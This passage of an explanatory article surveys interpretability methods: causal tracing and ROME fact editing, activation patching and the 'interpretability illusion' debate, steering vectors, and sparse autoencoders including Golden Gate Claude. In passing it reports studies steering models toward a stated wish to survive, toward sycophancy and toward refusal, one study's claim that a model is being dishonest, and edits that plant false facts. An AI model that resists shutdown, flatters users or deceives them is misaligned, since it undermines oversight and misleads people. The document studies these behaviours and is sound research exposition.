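The program repeats the third step for every layer and token to make a map. Restoring the vector at "city" after layer 15 might raise "Paris" only to 8%, a recovery of 4%. Restoring the last token's vector after the final layer always gives a recovery of 100%, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone, so that score doesn't show where the fact came from.

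Many experiments use a second real prompt instead of noise. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and copying one component's activation into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

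### Tracing facts and rewriting them

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the noise version, which they called causal tracing, to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

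In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lower layers then no longer helped, so its effect must have depended on the feed-forward blocks above it. The researchers proposed that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed its full name, and that attention later carries the result to the last token.

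If that is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one such block. Their method, ROME, treats the block's second weight matrix *W* as a lookup table that turns a key vector *k*, standing for the subject, into a value vector *v*, standing for what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME first computes *k* by averaging the block's activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a *v* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally it replaces *W* with

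*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

where *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to *v* − *Wk*, the difference between the value wanted and the one the table returns now. Of all the matrices that return *v* for *k*, this one disturbs the other stored pairs least. A patch lasts for one run, but this edit stays in the weights.

The researchers tested ROME on false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer, how often it still did when they reworded the prompt, and how often it kept the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

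| Method | New answer | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts to be more consistent with the inserted facts than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction, so teaching a model a new location for the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about that city's landmark.

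Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where they had found the strongest effects with causal tracing. They took this to confirm that the facts were stored there.

### The best place to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked that agreement one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the recovery at several layers and how well ROME worked at those layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should succeed most where recovery is highest.

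Tracing results did not predict where editing would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between recovery in tracing and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change, yet editing the normal layers worked for those facts too. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

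Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Nearly all the variation was between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than about 3% of additional variation. It did best when the editing task imitated tracing by forcing the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, but even then the choice of layer predicted editing success much better.

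Their explanation is that information builds up across layers, and a strong edit in one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think causal tracing reveals where the activations carry factual information, but that is a different question from where changing the weights will work best. They also say tracing helped Meng and colleagues choose which token to edit. The evidence comes from short English prompts and two models that are small by current standards, but it undermines a common argument in earlier research, that a successful edit proves the edited site was the right one.

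### Testing a complete hypothesis

Tracing tests whether a site matters, while causal abstraction tests whether a network as a whole follows a particular procedure. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates causal abstraction with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum in some hidden unit, and then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the stored sum would be 4 and the output 9. For 4, 5, 6, the stored sum would be 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the stored sum in the first calculation with the one from the second should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14.

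A researcher then makes the same swap in the real network, at the unit she thinks holds the sum, and checks whether the network returns 14. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still do badly on this measure if it adds the numbers in a different way from the one hypothesized. Mediation analysis is a simple case of this framework, in which the hypothesis contains only an input, one mediator and an output.

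Knowing where to make the swap is the hard part. A concept often lies along a direction that runs through many neurons, and there are infinitely many directions to try. Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching only the vector's component along it produces the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The search therefore selects for patches that produce those outputs, whatever the reason they do so.

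### A patch that succeeds by another route

Makelov and colleagues showed how such a search can go wrong. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

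When the network runs on 1, its hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and we can patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 5. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and this patch spreads the difference over the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, although the network normally uses neither of these units to copy a number.

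They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. In one test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John hands someone milk, and the model has to supply that person's name. It answers "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran distributed alignment search on that block, and also on the residual stream just after it, to find a direction for the position of the names. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured the percentage by which this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

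| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that does not affect the next step of the computation. Removing it hardly mattered in the residual stream, but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward block. Patching the block's whole vector made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues called the direction in the block an "interpretability illusion". They found an even stronger one after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

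They also offered an explanation for Hase and colleagues' result. A ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in a feed-forward block. The edit could therefore work by activating a normally inactive pathway, even if the block doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a good explanation can fail the test in the second row of the table. In the copying network, they split the direction of the third unit, which carries the number, into a part that affects the output and a part that does not. Patching along only the first part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

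That calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its own length, which is shorter than the original direction. Rescaling it to full length before patching makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote and expect it to strengthen their case, but with these numbers it weakens it. Rescaling does not fix the test either, because the direction between the first two units passes in the same way. The copying network is too simple to settle the argument.

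Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The percentage measure can also mislead, since a fall from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right name would count as a reduction of about half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that a model usually combines several components, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that the search in the experiments on facts used one pair of facts for both training and testing, so the direction may not work for any others.

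The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, close to the original figures. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that has an effect only during an intervention. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair.

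A successful patch proves only that the change is sufficient for the effect in that model and on those prompts, not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues had further evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction they found. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The heads that earlier research had identified as the source of the position signal also write to it. Sufficiency may be enough for someone who adds a steering vector to make a model more polite.

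## How is a direction found and added while a model writes?

Steering a model to be more polite takes only one vector, which the researcher computes beforehand from examples. A program adds this vector to the activations while the model writes. Patching would need a matching polite run for every text the model writes. Steering doesn't change the weights, so leaving the vector out restores the original behaviour.

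### The procedure in four steps

Suppose a company wants to control how much its model flatters users. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in the behaviour, such as the same question with a flattering answer and with a frank one.
2. Run the model on each text and save the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token, for example the last.
3. In each pair, subtract the frank text's vector from the flattering text's vector, then average these differences over all pairs.
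4. While the model writes something new, multiply the average by a chosen number and add it to the vector at that layer, at every token the model generates.

In symbols, for *N* pairs,

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h*ᵢ⁺ and *h*ᵢ⁻ are the saved vectors for the flattering and the frank text of pair *i*, *v* is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A positive α makes the model more flattering, and a negative α makes it less flattering. Researchers call *v* a difference of means because subtracting the average frank vector from the average flattering vector gives the same vector.

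The two texts in a pair also differ in wording and length. Chance differences tend to cancel out over many pairs, but any difference that regularly accompanies the flattery also ends up in the vector.

### An example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical model, each activation has only two numbers, and the vocabulary is "great", "awful" and a full stop. We want the model to write favourable restaurant reviews, and we have two pairs of examples.

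| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |

The average difference is *v* = (2, 0). The pairs disagree about the second number, so it averages to zero.

To keep the arithmetic short, we steer after the last layer, where only the output matrix is left to apply. Its entries are (1, 0) for "great", (−1, 0) for "awful" and (0, 1) for the full stop. A token's score is the dot product of its entry with the activation, so adding α*v* raises the score of "great" by 2α, lowers that of "awful" by 2α and doesn't change the full stop's score.

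After "The soup was", the activation is (−1, −2) and the scores are −1, 1 and −2. With a strength of 1, the activation becomes (1, −2) and the scores become 1, −1 and −2. After "The soup was great", the unsteered activation is (0, 3), which strongly favours a full stop. Softmax gives these probabilities:

| Strength | "great" after "The soup was" | "awful" after "The soup was" | Full stop after "great" | A second "great" |
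|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 84% | 91% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | over 99% | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

A strength of 1 reverses the review, but a strength of 3 makes the model write "great" over and over, because the program adds the same vector where the sentence should end. Real models usually have many layers after the point of intervention, which makes the effect harder to calculate, so researchers try several layers and strengths and read or score the results.

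### Four methods from 2023

Researchers working on images had already made faces smile by moving a generative model's activations along a direction. For text, methods from 2020 and 2022 used gradients to compute the change in activations, so they needed a new optimisation for each text or each vector.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found a direction from a single pair of prompts, without using gradients. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", for example, and subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. It then scales the difference and adds it to the activations at the first tokens of the user's prompt. The change affects the generated tokens only through attention. An unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model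 continued it with a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues displayed the most striking of the first three completions for each vector, so these examples don't show what is typical.

Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Changing the tone of a text was harder. OPT, an open model from Meta, continued negative film reviews in a positive tone 44.5% of the time without steering and 56.4% with it. Steering also raised the disfluency of OPT's text, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 9.4 to 21.0.

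Independently, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models more truthful by steering individual attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs. For every head in LLaMA-7B, another open model from Meta, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3%. They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, changing each head's output *o* at every generated token to

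*o*′ = *o* + ασθ

where θ points from the average false answer to the average true one, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. They set α to 15.

Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each written answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by replying "I have no comment" every time. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. As the steering strength increased, the score rose and then fell, and LLaMA-7B more often declined to comment.

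The choice of direction mattered a great deal. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' weight directions, and 42.3% with the difference of means. The probe's direction best separates true answers from false ones, yet adding it raised the score by only 4.3 points. The steering vectors came from other TruthfulQA questions, so the test was close to the training data. On two sets of ordinary factual questions, the gains were 4.7 and 1.5 points. When Li and colleagues restricted every method to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, putting sample questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering (49.5% against 43.5%).

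In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues look for directions without labelling each example. To find one for truthfulness, they ask the model how much truthfulness a statement contains and save the activation just before it replies. For a process such as lying, they instruct the model to be honest or dishonest and save its activations throughout the answer. They subtract the activations in pairs and apply principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences vary most. In the restaurant example, reversing the sign of every second difference gives (2, −1) and (−2, −1). These vary only in the first number, so the analysis finds the same line as the difference of means. The analysis does not show which end of the line is favourable, so they use a few labelled examples to choose the sign.

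Zou and colleagues tested the truthfulness direction on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The largest Llama 2 chat model gave the correct answer the highest probability on 29.9% of the questions. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the direction raised accuracy to as much as 69.8%. They conclude that the model often knows the correct answer and is being dishonest. But asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words had already raised accuracy to 59.2%. The first score may be low partly because a sentence's probability also depends on how common it is in ordinary text, whether or not it is true.

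To control a model, Zou and colleagues add or subtract the vector, remove the activation's component along it, or push the activation further toward whichever side of the vector it already leans, with *h*′ = *h* + sign(*h* · *v*) *v*. They also propose computing a new vector for each input by running it under two opposite prompts and subtracting the activations. This worked much better than a fixed vector but requires extra runs of the model. They report that increasing honesty with their methods raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

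Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same four-step procedure as above in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question with a different final answer letter, A or B. They took the difference of means at that letter over hundreds of pairs and added it at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found the strongest effects around layer 13.

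They tested seven behaviours, each on 50 new questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that expressed a wish to survive was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 at strength 1 and 0.28 at strength −1. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the probability was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 at strength 1 and 0.56 at strength −1, so adding the vector did not make the model more sycophantic on this test. The effect on sycophancy was clearer in free text. When a user suggested eating only dessert, the smaller model's reply called this a great idea at strength 2 and warned against it at strength −2.

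Stronger steering lowered the quality of the text, so Panickssery and colleagues used small multipliers. They attributed the need for small multipliers to adding the vector at every token, and suggested trying fewer, more carefully chosen tokens.

| Method | Vector | Where a program adds it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | Difference between two prompts | Residual stream at one layer, first tokens of the prompt | Found by search, typically below 15 |
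| Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues) | Difference of means over labelled answers | Outputs of 48 attention heads, every generated token | 15 standard deviations |
| Representation engineering (Zou and colleagues) | Principal component of paired differences, or a new difference for each input | One or more layers | Set for each task |
| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Difference of means over hundreds of A/B pairs | Residual stream at one layer, every token after the prompt | Mostly 1 or −1 |

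The strengths are not comparable between methods, because the vectors have different lengths.

### Which activations to record

All four methods depend on which activations are averaged. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied this choice and kept the intervention method the same. One goal was to make a model use many emoji. They could record activations from an instruction to do so, from an answer full of emoji, or from both. They could then use the last token's activation or average over all tokens.

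Across three models and four kinds of behaviour, the last token of the prompt worked best, with an average success rate of 47.6%. Averaging over the answer alone gave 19.8%, although the emoji appear in the answer. Ye and colleagues explain that the last prompt token reflects the model's state when it is about to produce the behaviour, while tokens in the answer reflect what it has already written. Averaging over the prompt and answer together did nearly as well as the last prompt token, at 42.6%, and slightly better for one of the three models. These rates are the best each choice achieved across many layers and strengths, so a first attempt would probably do worse.

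### Do concepts lie along straight lines?

Adding the same vector to every activation makes sense only if a concept has roughly the same direction in all of them. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write it as

*h* = Σ β*c* *r*c + ε

where each *r*c is the direction of a concept *c*, β*c* is the amount of that concept in the activation, and ε is whatever remains. If this is correct, adding α*r*c changes the amount of one concept by α and leaves the others alone.

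Linear probes provide some evidence that a concept's direction stays at least partly the same across texts, since they could not otherwise detect the concept in new texts. Successful steering is stronger evidence, because it shows that later layers respond to the direction. Panickssery and colleagues found that a vector from layer 13 also had an effect at other layers, though much less from about layer 17 onwards, and that vectors from the base model worked in the chat model. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on a single direction.

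This doesn't prove that concepts lie on straight lines everywhere. A short stretch of a gentle curve is nearly straight, so a small step along a fixed direction might work even if a large one would leave the curve. A concept may also need more than one direction. Li and colleagues trained a second probe that could use only directions at right angles to the first probe's direction, and it still distinguished true from false answers better than chance.

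Some newer methods replace the straight step. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls behaviour by rotating activations. COAST, a method that Zhu and Zhu tested, turns an activation until it makes a chosen angle with the steering vector and keeps its length the same. If *v̂* and *û* are vectors of length 1, with *v̂* along the steering vector and *û* along the part of *h* at right angles to it, the result for an angle θ is

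*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ (cos θ *v̂* + sin θ *û*)

In the restaurant example, an angle of 60° turns (−1, −2) into about (1.12, −1.94), which gives "great" a probability of 87%. At the next token, the same angle leaves the full stop with a probability of 74%. But an angle of 10° would make the model repeat "great" with a probability of 92%, so keeping the length fixed does not prevent oversteering. Rotation replaces the straight step, but it still needs a direction to turn towards, so it still relies on the idea that a direction represents the concept.

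Learned flows go further. In flow matching, developers train a network *u* that gives a direction of travel for every point in activation space, and a program follows it in many small steps:

*h*′ = *h* + ∫₀¹ *u*(*h*(*t*), *t*) d*t*

The direction may change along the path, so the path can curve, and the direction may also differ between starting points. If *u* always returned α*v*, the result would be ordinary steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, cites the example of UniSteer, which uses a text description to guide the flow.

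Even with a good direction, one strength may not suit every input. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied what people infer from weaker words. Most listeners take "some pets" to mean "not all pets", but few take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho shifted the activations of sentences covering 121 such word pairs towards the "not all" kind of reading. A uniform strength produced this reading far more often in all four models, but it erased the differences between words, leaving a correlation of between −0.02 and 0.05 with the unsteered ranking. Using five strengths for different groups of words raised the correlation to between 0.27 and 0.39, though some of that order came from the grouping itself. Cho compared stored activations and did not have the models write anything.

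### Prompting as an intervention on activations

An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change at every token. They first let the model write an answer with an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. Then they ran the model on the same answer without the instruction and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. For token *i*,

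*h*ᵢ(with instruction) = *h*ᵢ(without instruction) + Δᵢ

This holds for any prompt, because it defines Δᵢ as the difference. Ordinary steering adds the same α*v* at every token, so prompting would match it only if Δᵢ had the same direction and length at every token.

The lengths varied widely. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The changes were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar variation with other traits and models.

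They therefore replaced the constant strength with one that depends on the activation at each token:

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + α λ(*h*ᵢ) *z*

λ(*h*ᵢ) = max(0, *w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

The vector *z* is the steering direction, while *w* and *b* determine how strongly to steer at each token. The gate function λ returns zero whenever *w* · *h*ᵢ + *b* is negative, so the program adds nothing. Training adjusts *z*, *w* and *b* to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those under the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte use only answers in which the instruction worked and the text remained coherent.

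A gate would solve the problem in the restaurant example. If *z* = (2, 0), *w* = (0, −½) and *b* = 0, the gate behaves differently at the two positions. After "The soup was", the activation is (−1, −2), so λ is 1 and the program adds the full vector. After "great", the activation is (0, 3), so λ is 0 and the full stop keeps its probability of 91%. Even at a strength of 3, the model now writes "great" once and ends the sentence normally.

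Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). They adjusted the strength of each method until a language model rated the answers' coherence at 80 out of 100, then compared how strongly the answers expressed the trait, also scored out of 100.

| Intervention at one layer | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
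| Constant strength, trained to imitate prompting | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Gated strength, trained to imitate prompting | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

In the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from training the vector to imitate prompting, and the gate added roughly another 10 points. In Qwen, training alone did not help and the gate accounted for the whole gain. With interventions at every layer, the gate made almost no difference at this level of coherence, and in Llama 3.2 3B constant strength scored 98.9 and gated strength 98.6.

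One reason may be that later layers partly correct a constant intervention. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's changes to the activations were from those of prompting, relative to the size of prompting's changes, so not steering scores 1. Constant steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, meaning it left the activations further from their prompted values than no steering did. Several layers later, the score fell below 1. The gated method, applied at every layer and trained to imitate prompting, came closer to the effect of the original instruction from layer 10 onwards than a paraphrase of that instruction did. They saw this with sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B and found similar trends elsewhere.

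The gate changes the length of the added vector but not its direction, so the method still uses one direction per behaviour. One direction was not enough for some instructions about format and language. For several of them, training barely reduced the distance from the prompted activations, which suggests that these instructions change activations along more than one direction.

### Steering a single token

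If prompting barely changes many tokens, a program may not need to steer all of them. Zhu and Zhu tried steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. In one example, they asked the model how to make a dangerous drug. Steering the last prompt token towards refusal made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

In four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, these short interventions often kept much of the effect of steering every token and damaged general ability less. They affected how a model formatted its final answer to a mathematics problem, long after the steering had stopped. In some cases, steering every token was still more effective.

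Zhu and Zhu explain part of this through attention, since later tokens read from the altered token in much the same way as they read from an instruction. For one attention head, with all other activations held fixed, they proved that under mild conditions some vector added to an existing token gives exactly the same output as an extra prompt token. They also estimated how much stronger a single-token intervention has to be. If a program would otherwise add the vector with strength λ at several tokens, the matching strength at token *j* alone is

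β = λ × (attention to all those tokens) / (attention to token *j*)

If the head gives token *j* a quarter of that attention, the single addition must be four times as strong.

This result fits with how prompts affect later tokens. One altered activation near the start can cause changes wherever later tokens attend to it, without a separate intervention each time. The words already written could have the same effect, since a model that has written "Sorry" will probably continue with a refusal. Zhu and Zhu's behavioural experiments do not separate these two explanations. A further experiment could separate them by steering one token, keeping the first few words the model writes, and letting an unsteered model continue from them.

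## Can activations be split into features that can be turned up or down?

To compute a steering vector, a researcher has to choose a behaviour and collect examples of it. This is little help in discovering which concepts a model represents, so researchers also train a second network to split activations into many directions, without specifying the concepts in advance. Each direction can then be used as a steering vector, if someone can work out what it does.

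### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many of the model's own neurons, the hidden units of its feed-forward blocks, respond to several unrelated things, so they don't provide a list of separate features. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who turned it up to get more Korean might get citations as well.

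The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with 30 neurons. Experiments like this showed that superposition occurs in small artificial networks.

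Suppose a network has two neurons and needs three concepts. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

bridge = (1, 0), rain = (−0.5, 0.87), tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now changes with all three concepts, so we can learn little from its value alone. We can learn more by comparing the activation with each concept's direction. For a text about a bridge, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If we count negative results as zero, only "bridge" remains. A text about a bridge in the rain gives (0.5, 0.87), which yields 0.5 for bridge, 0.5 for rain and 0 for tax. When all three concepts are present, their vectors cancel to (0, 0) and we can't recover any of them. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

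### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this condition to recover the directions. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation. In slightly simplified notation from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the two steps are

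*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Each *i* is one feature, a word that here means an entry in the SAE's dictionary and not an input such as income. The vector *e*ᵢ and the number *b*ᵢ determine when the feature is active, *f*ᵢ is how active it is, and *d*ᵢ is the direction it stands for. Training adjusts all of these, over a large collection of saved activations, to minimise the average of

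‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct activations accurately by using a huge number of features at once, which would explain nothing. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise make every *f*ᵢ tiny and every direction long, lowering the penalty without using fewer features.

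The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active a feature is. If one feature of length 1 accounts for an activation at strength *a*, and the SAE estimates that strength as *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues call this underestimation shrinkage and believe it does significant harm.

Nobody labels the activations beforehand. After training, researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

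### Clamping a feature

To turn a feature up or down, a program runs the SAE on the residual stream in the middle of a forward pass and sets *f*ᵢ to a chosen value *c*. This is called clamping. The SAE's copy of the activation is never perfect, so the program adds the reconstruction error back unchanged. Everything except the clamped feature then cancels, and the new activation is

*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *f*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ

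This is steering with *d*ᵢ as the steering vector, except that the program adds less where the feature is already active, so every token ends up with the same amount *c* of the feature.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the activation is (−1, 1.7), which represents rain at a strength of about 2 and no bridge. If the bridge feature never exceeded 3 in the training data and we clamp it to ten times that, the program adds 30 × (1, 0) and the activation becomes (29, 1.7). This turns off the rain feature, because the dot product of its direction with the activation is now about −13. Features interfere much less in a real residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions, but a large enough change along one direction will still disturb every feature whose direction is not exactly at right angles to it.

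### Claude 3 Sonnet and the bridge

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Earlier SAEs had worked on much smaller models. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

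One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages, and also in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to a variable misspelled "rihgt" in a program, to division by zero and to other mistakes in code, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. To check that the model used such features, the researchers clamped them to fixed values. The table gives these values as multiples of each feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data.

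| Feature | Clamped to | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | A description of itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | A mention of a bridge that it otherwise left out |
| Errors in code | 3 | An error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | The output that faulty code would have given without the mistake |
| Addition | 5 | 3 as the result of multiplying 1 by 2 |

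Interesting effects usually required setting a feature to a value outside its natural range. The researchers suspect this is because they changed only one feature, while related features are normally active together. At values around 100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try the bridge feature for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the altered model would suggest paying the bridge's toll when asked how to spend $10, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic contrasted altering the model this way with telling it to play a part, and called the alteration a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

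The demonstration shows that the feature has a strong and recognisable effect, but the bridge also appeared in answers where it wasn't useful. The researchers picked the examples in the paper and did not rigorously compare features with other ways of steering. Their list of features was also far from complete. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that the list was orders of magnitude short, and that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude.

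### A test on social bias

Five months later, Esin Durmus and others at Anthropic measured how steering a feature affects a model's other behaviour. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of 29 features related to social bias and political views, all from the 34-million-feature SAE. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and gave it two tests of knowledge and two sets of questions on bias and political opinion.

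Steering values between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The post refers to the earlier paper for its method. If the two use the same units, the value of 10 that made the model describe itself as a bridge was well outside this range.

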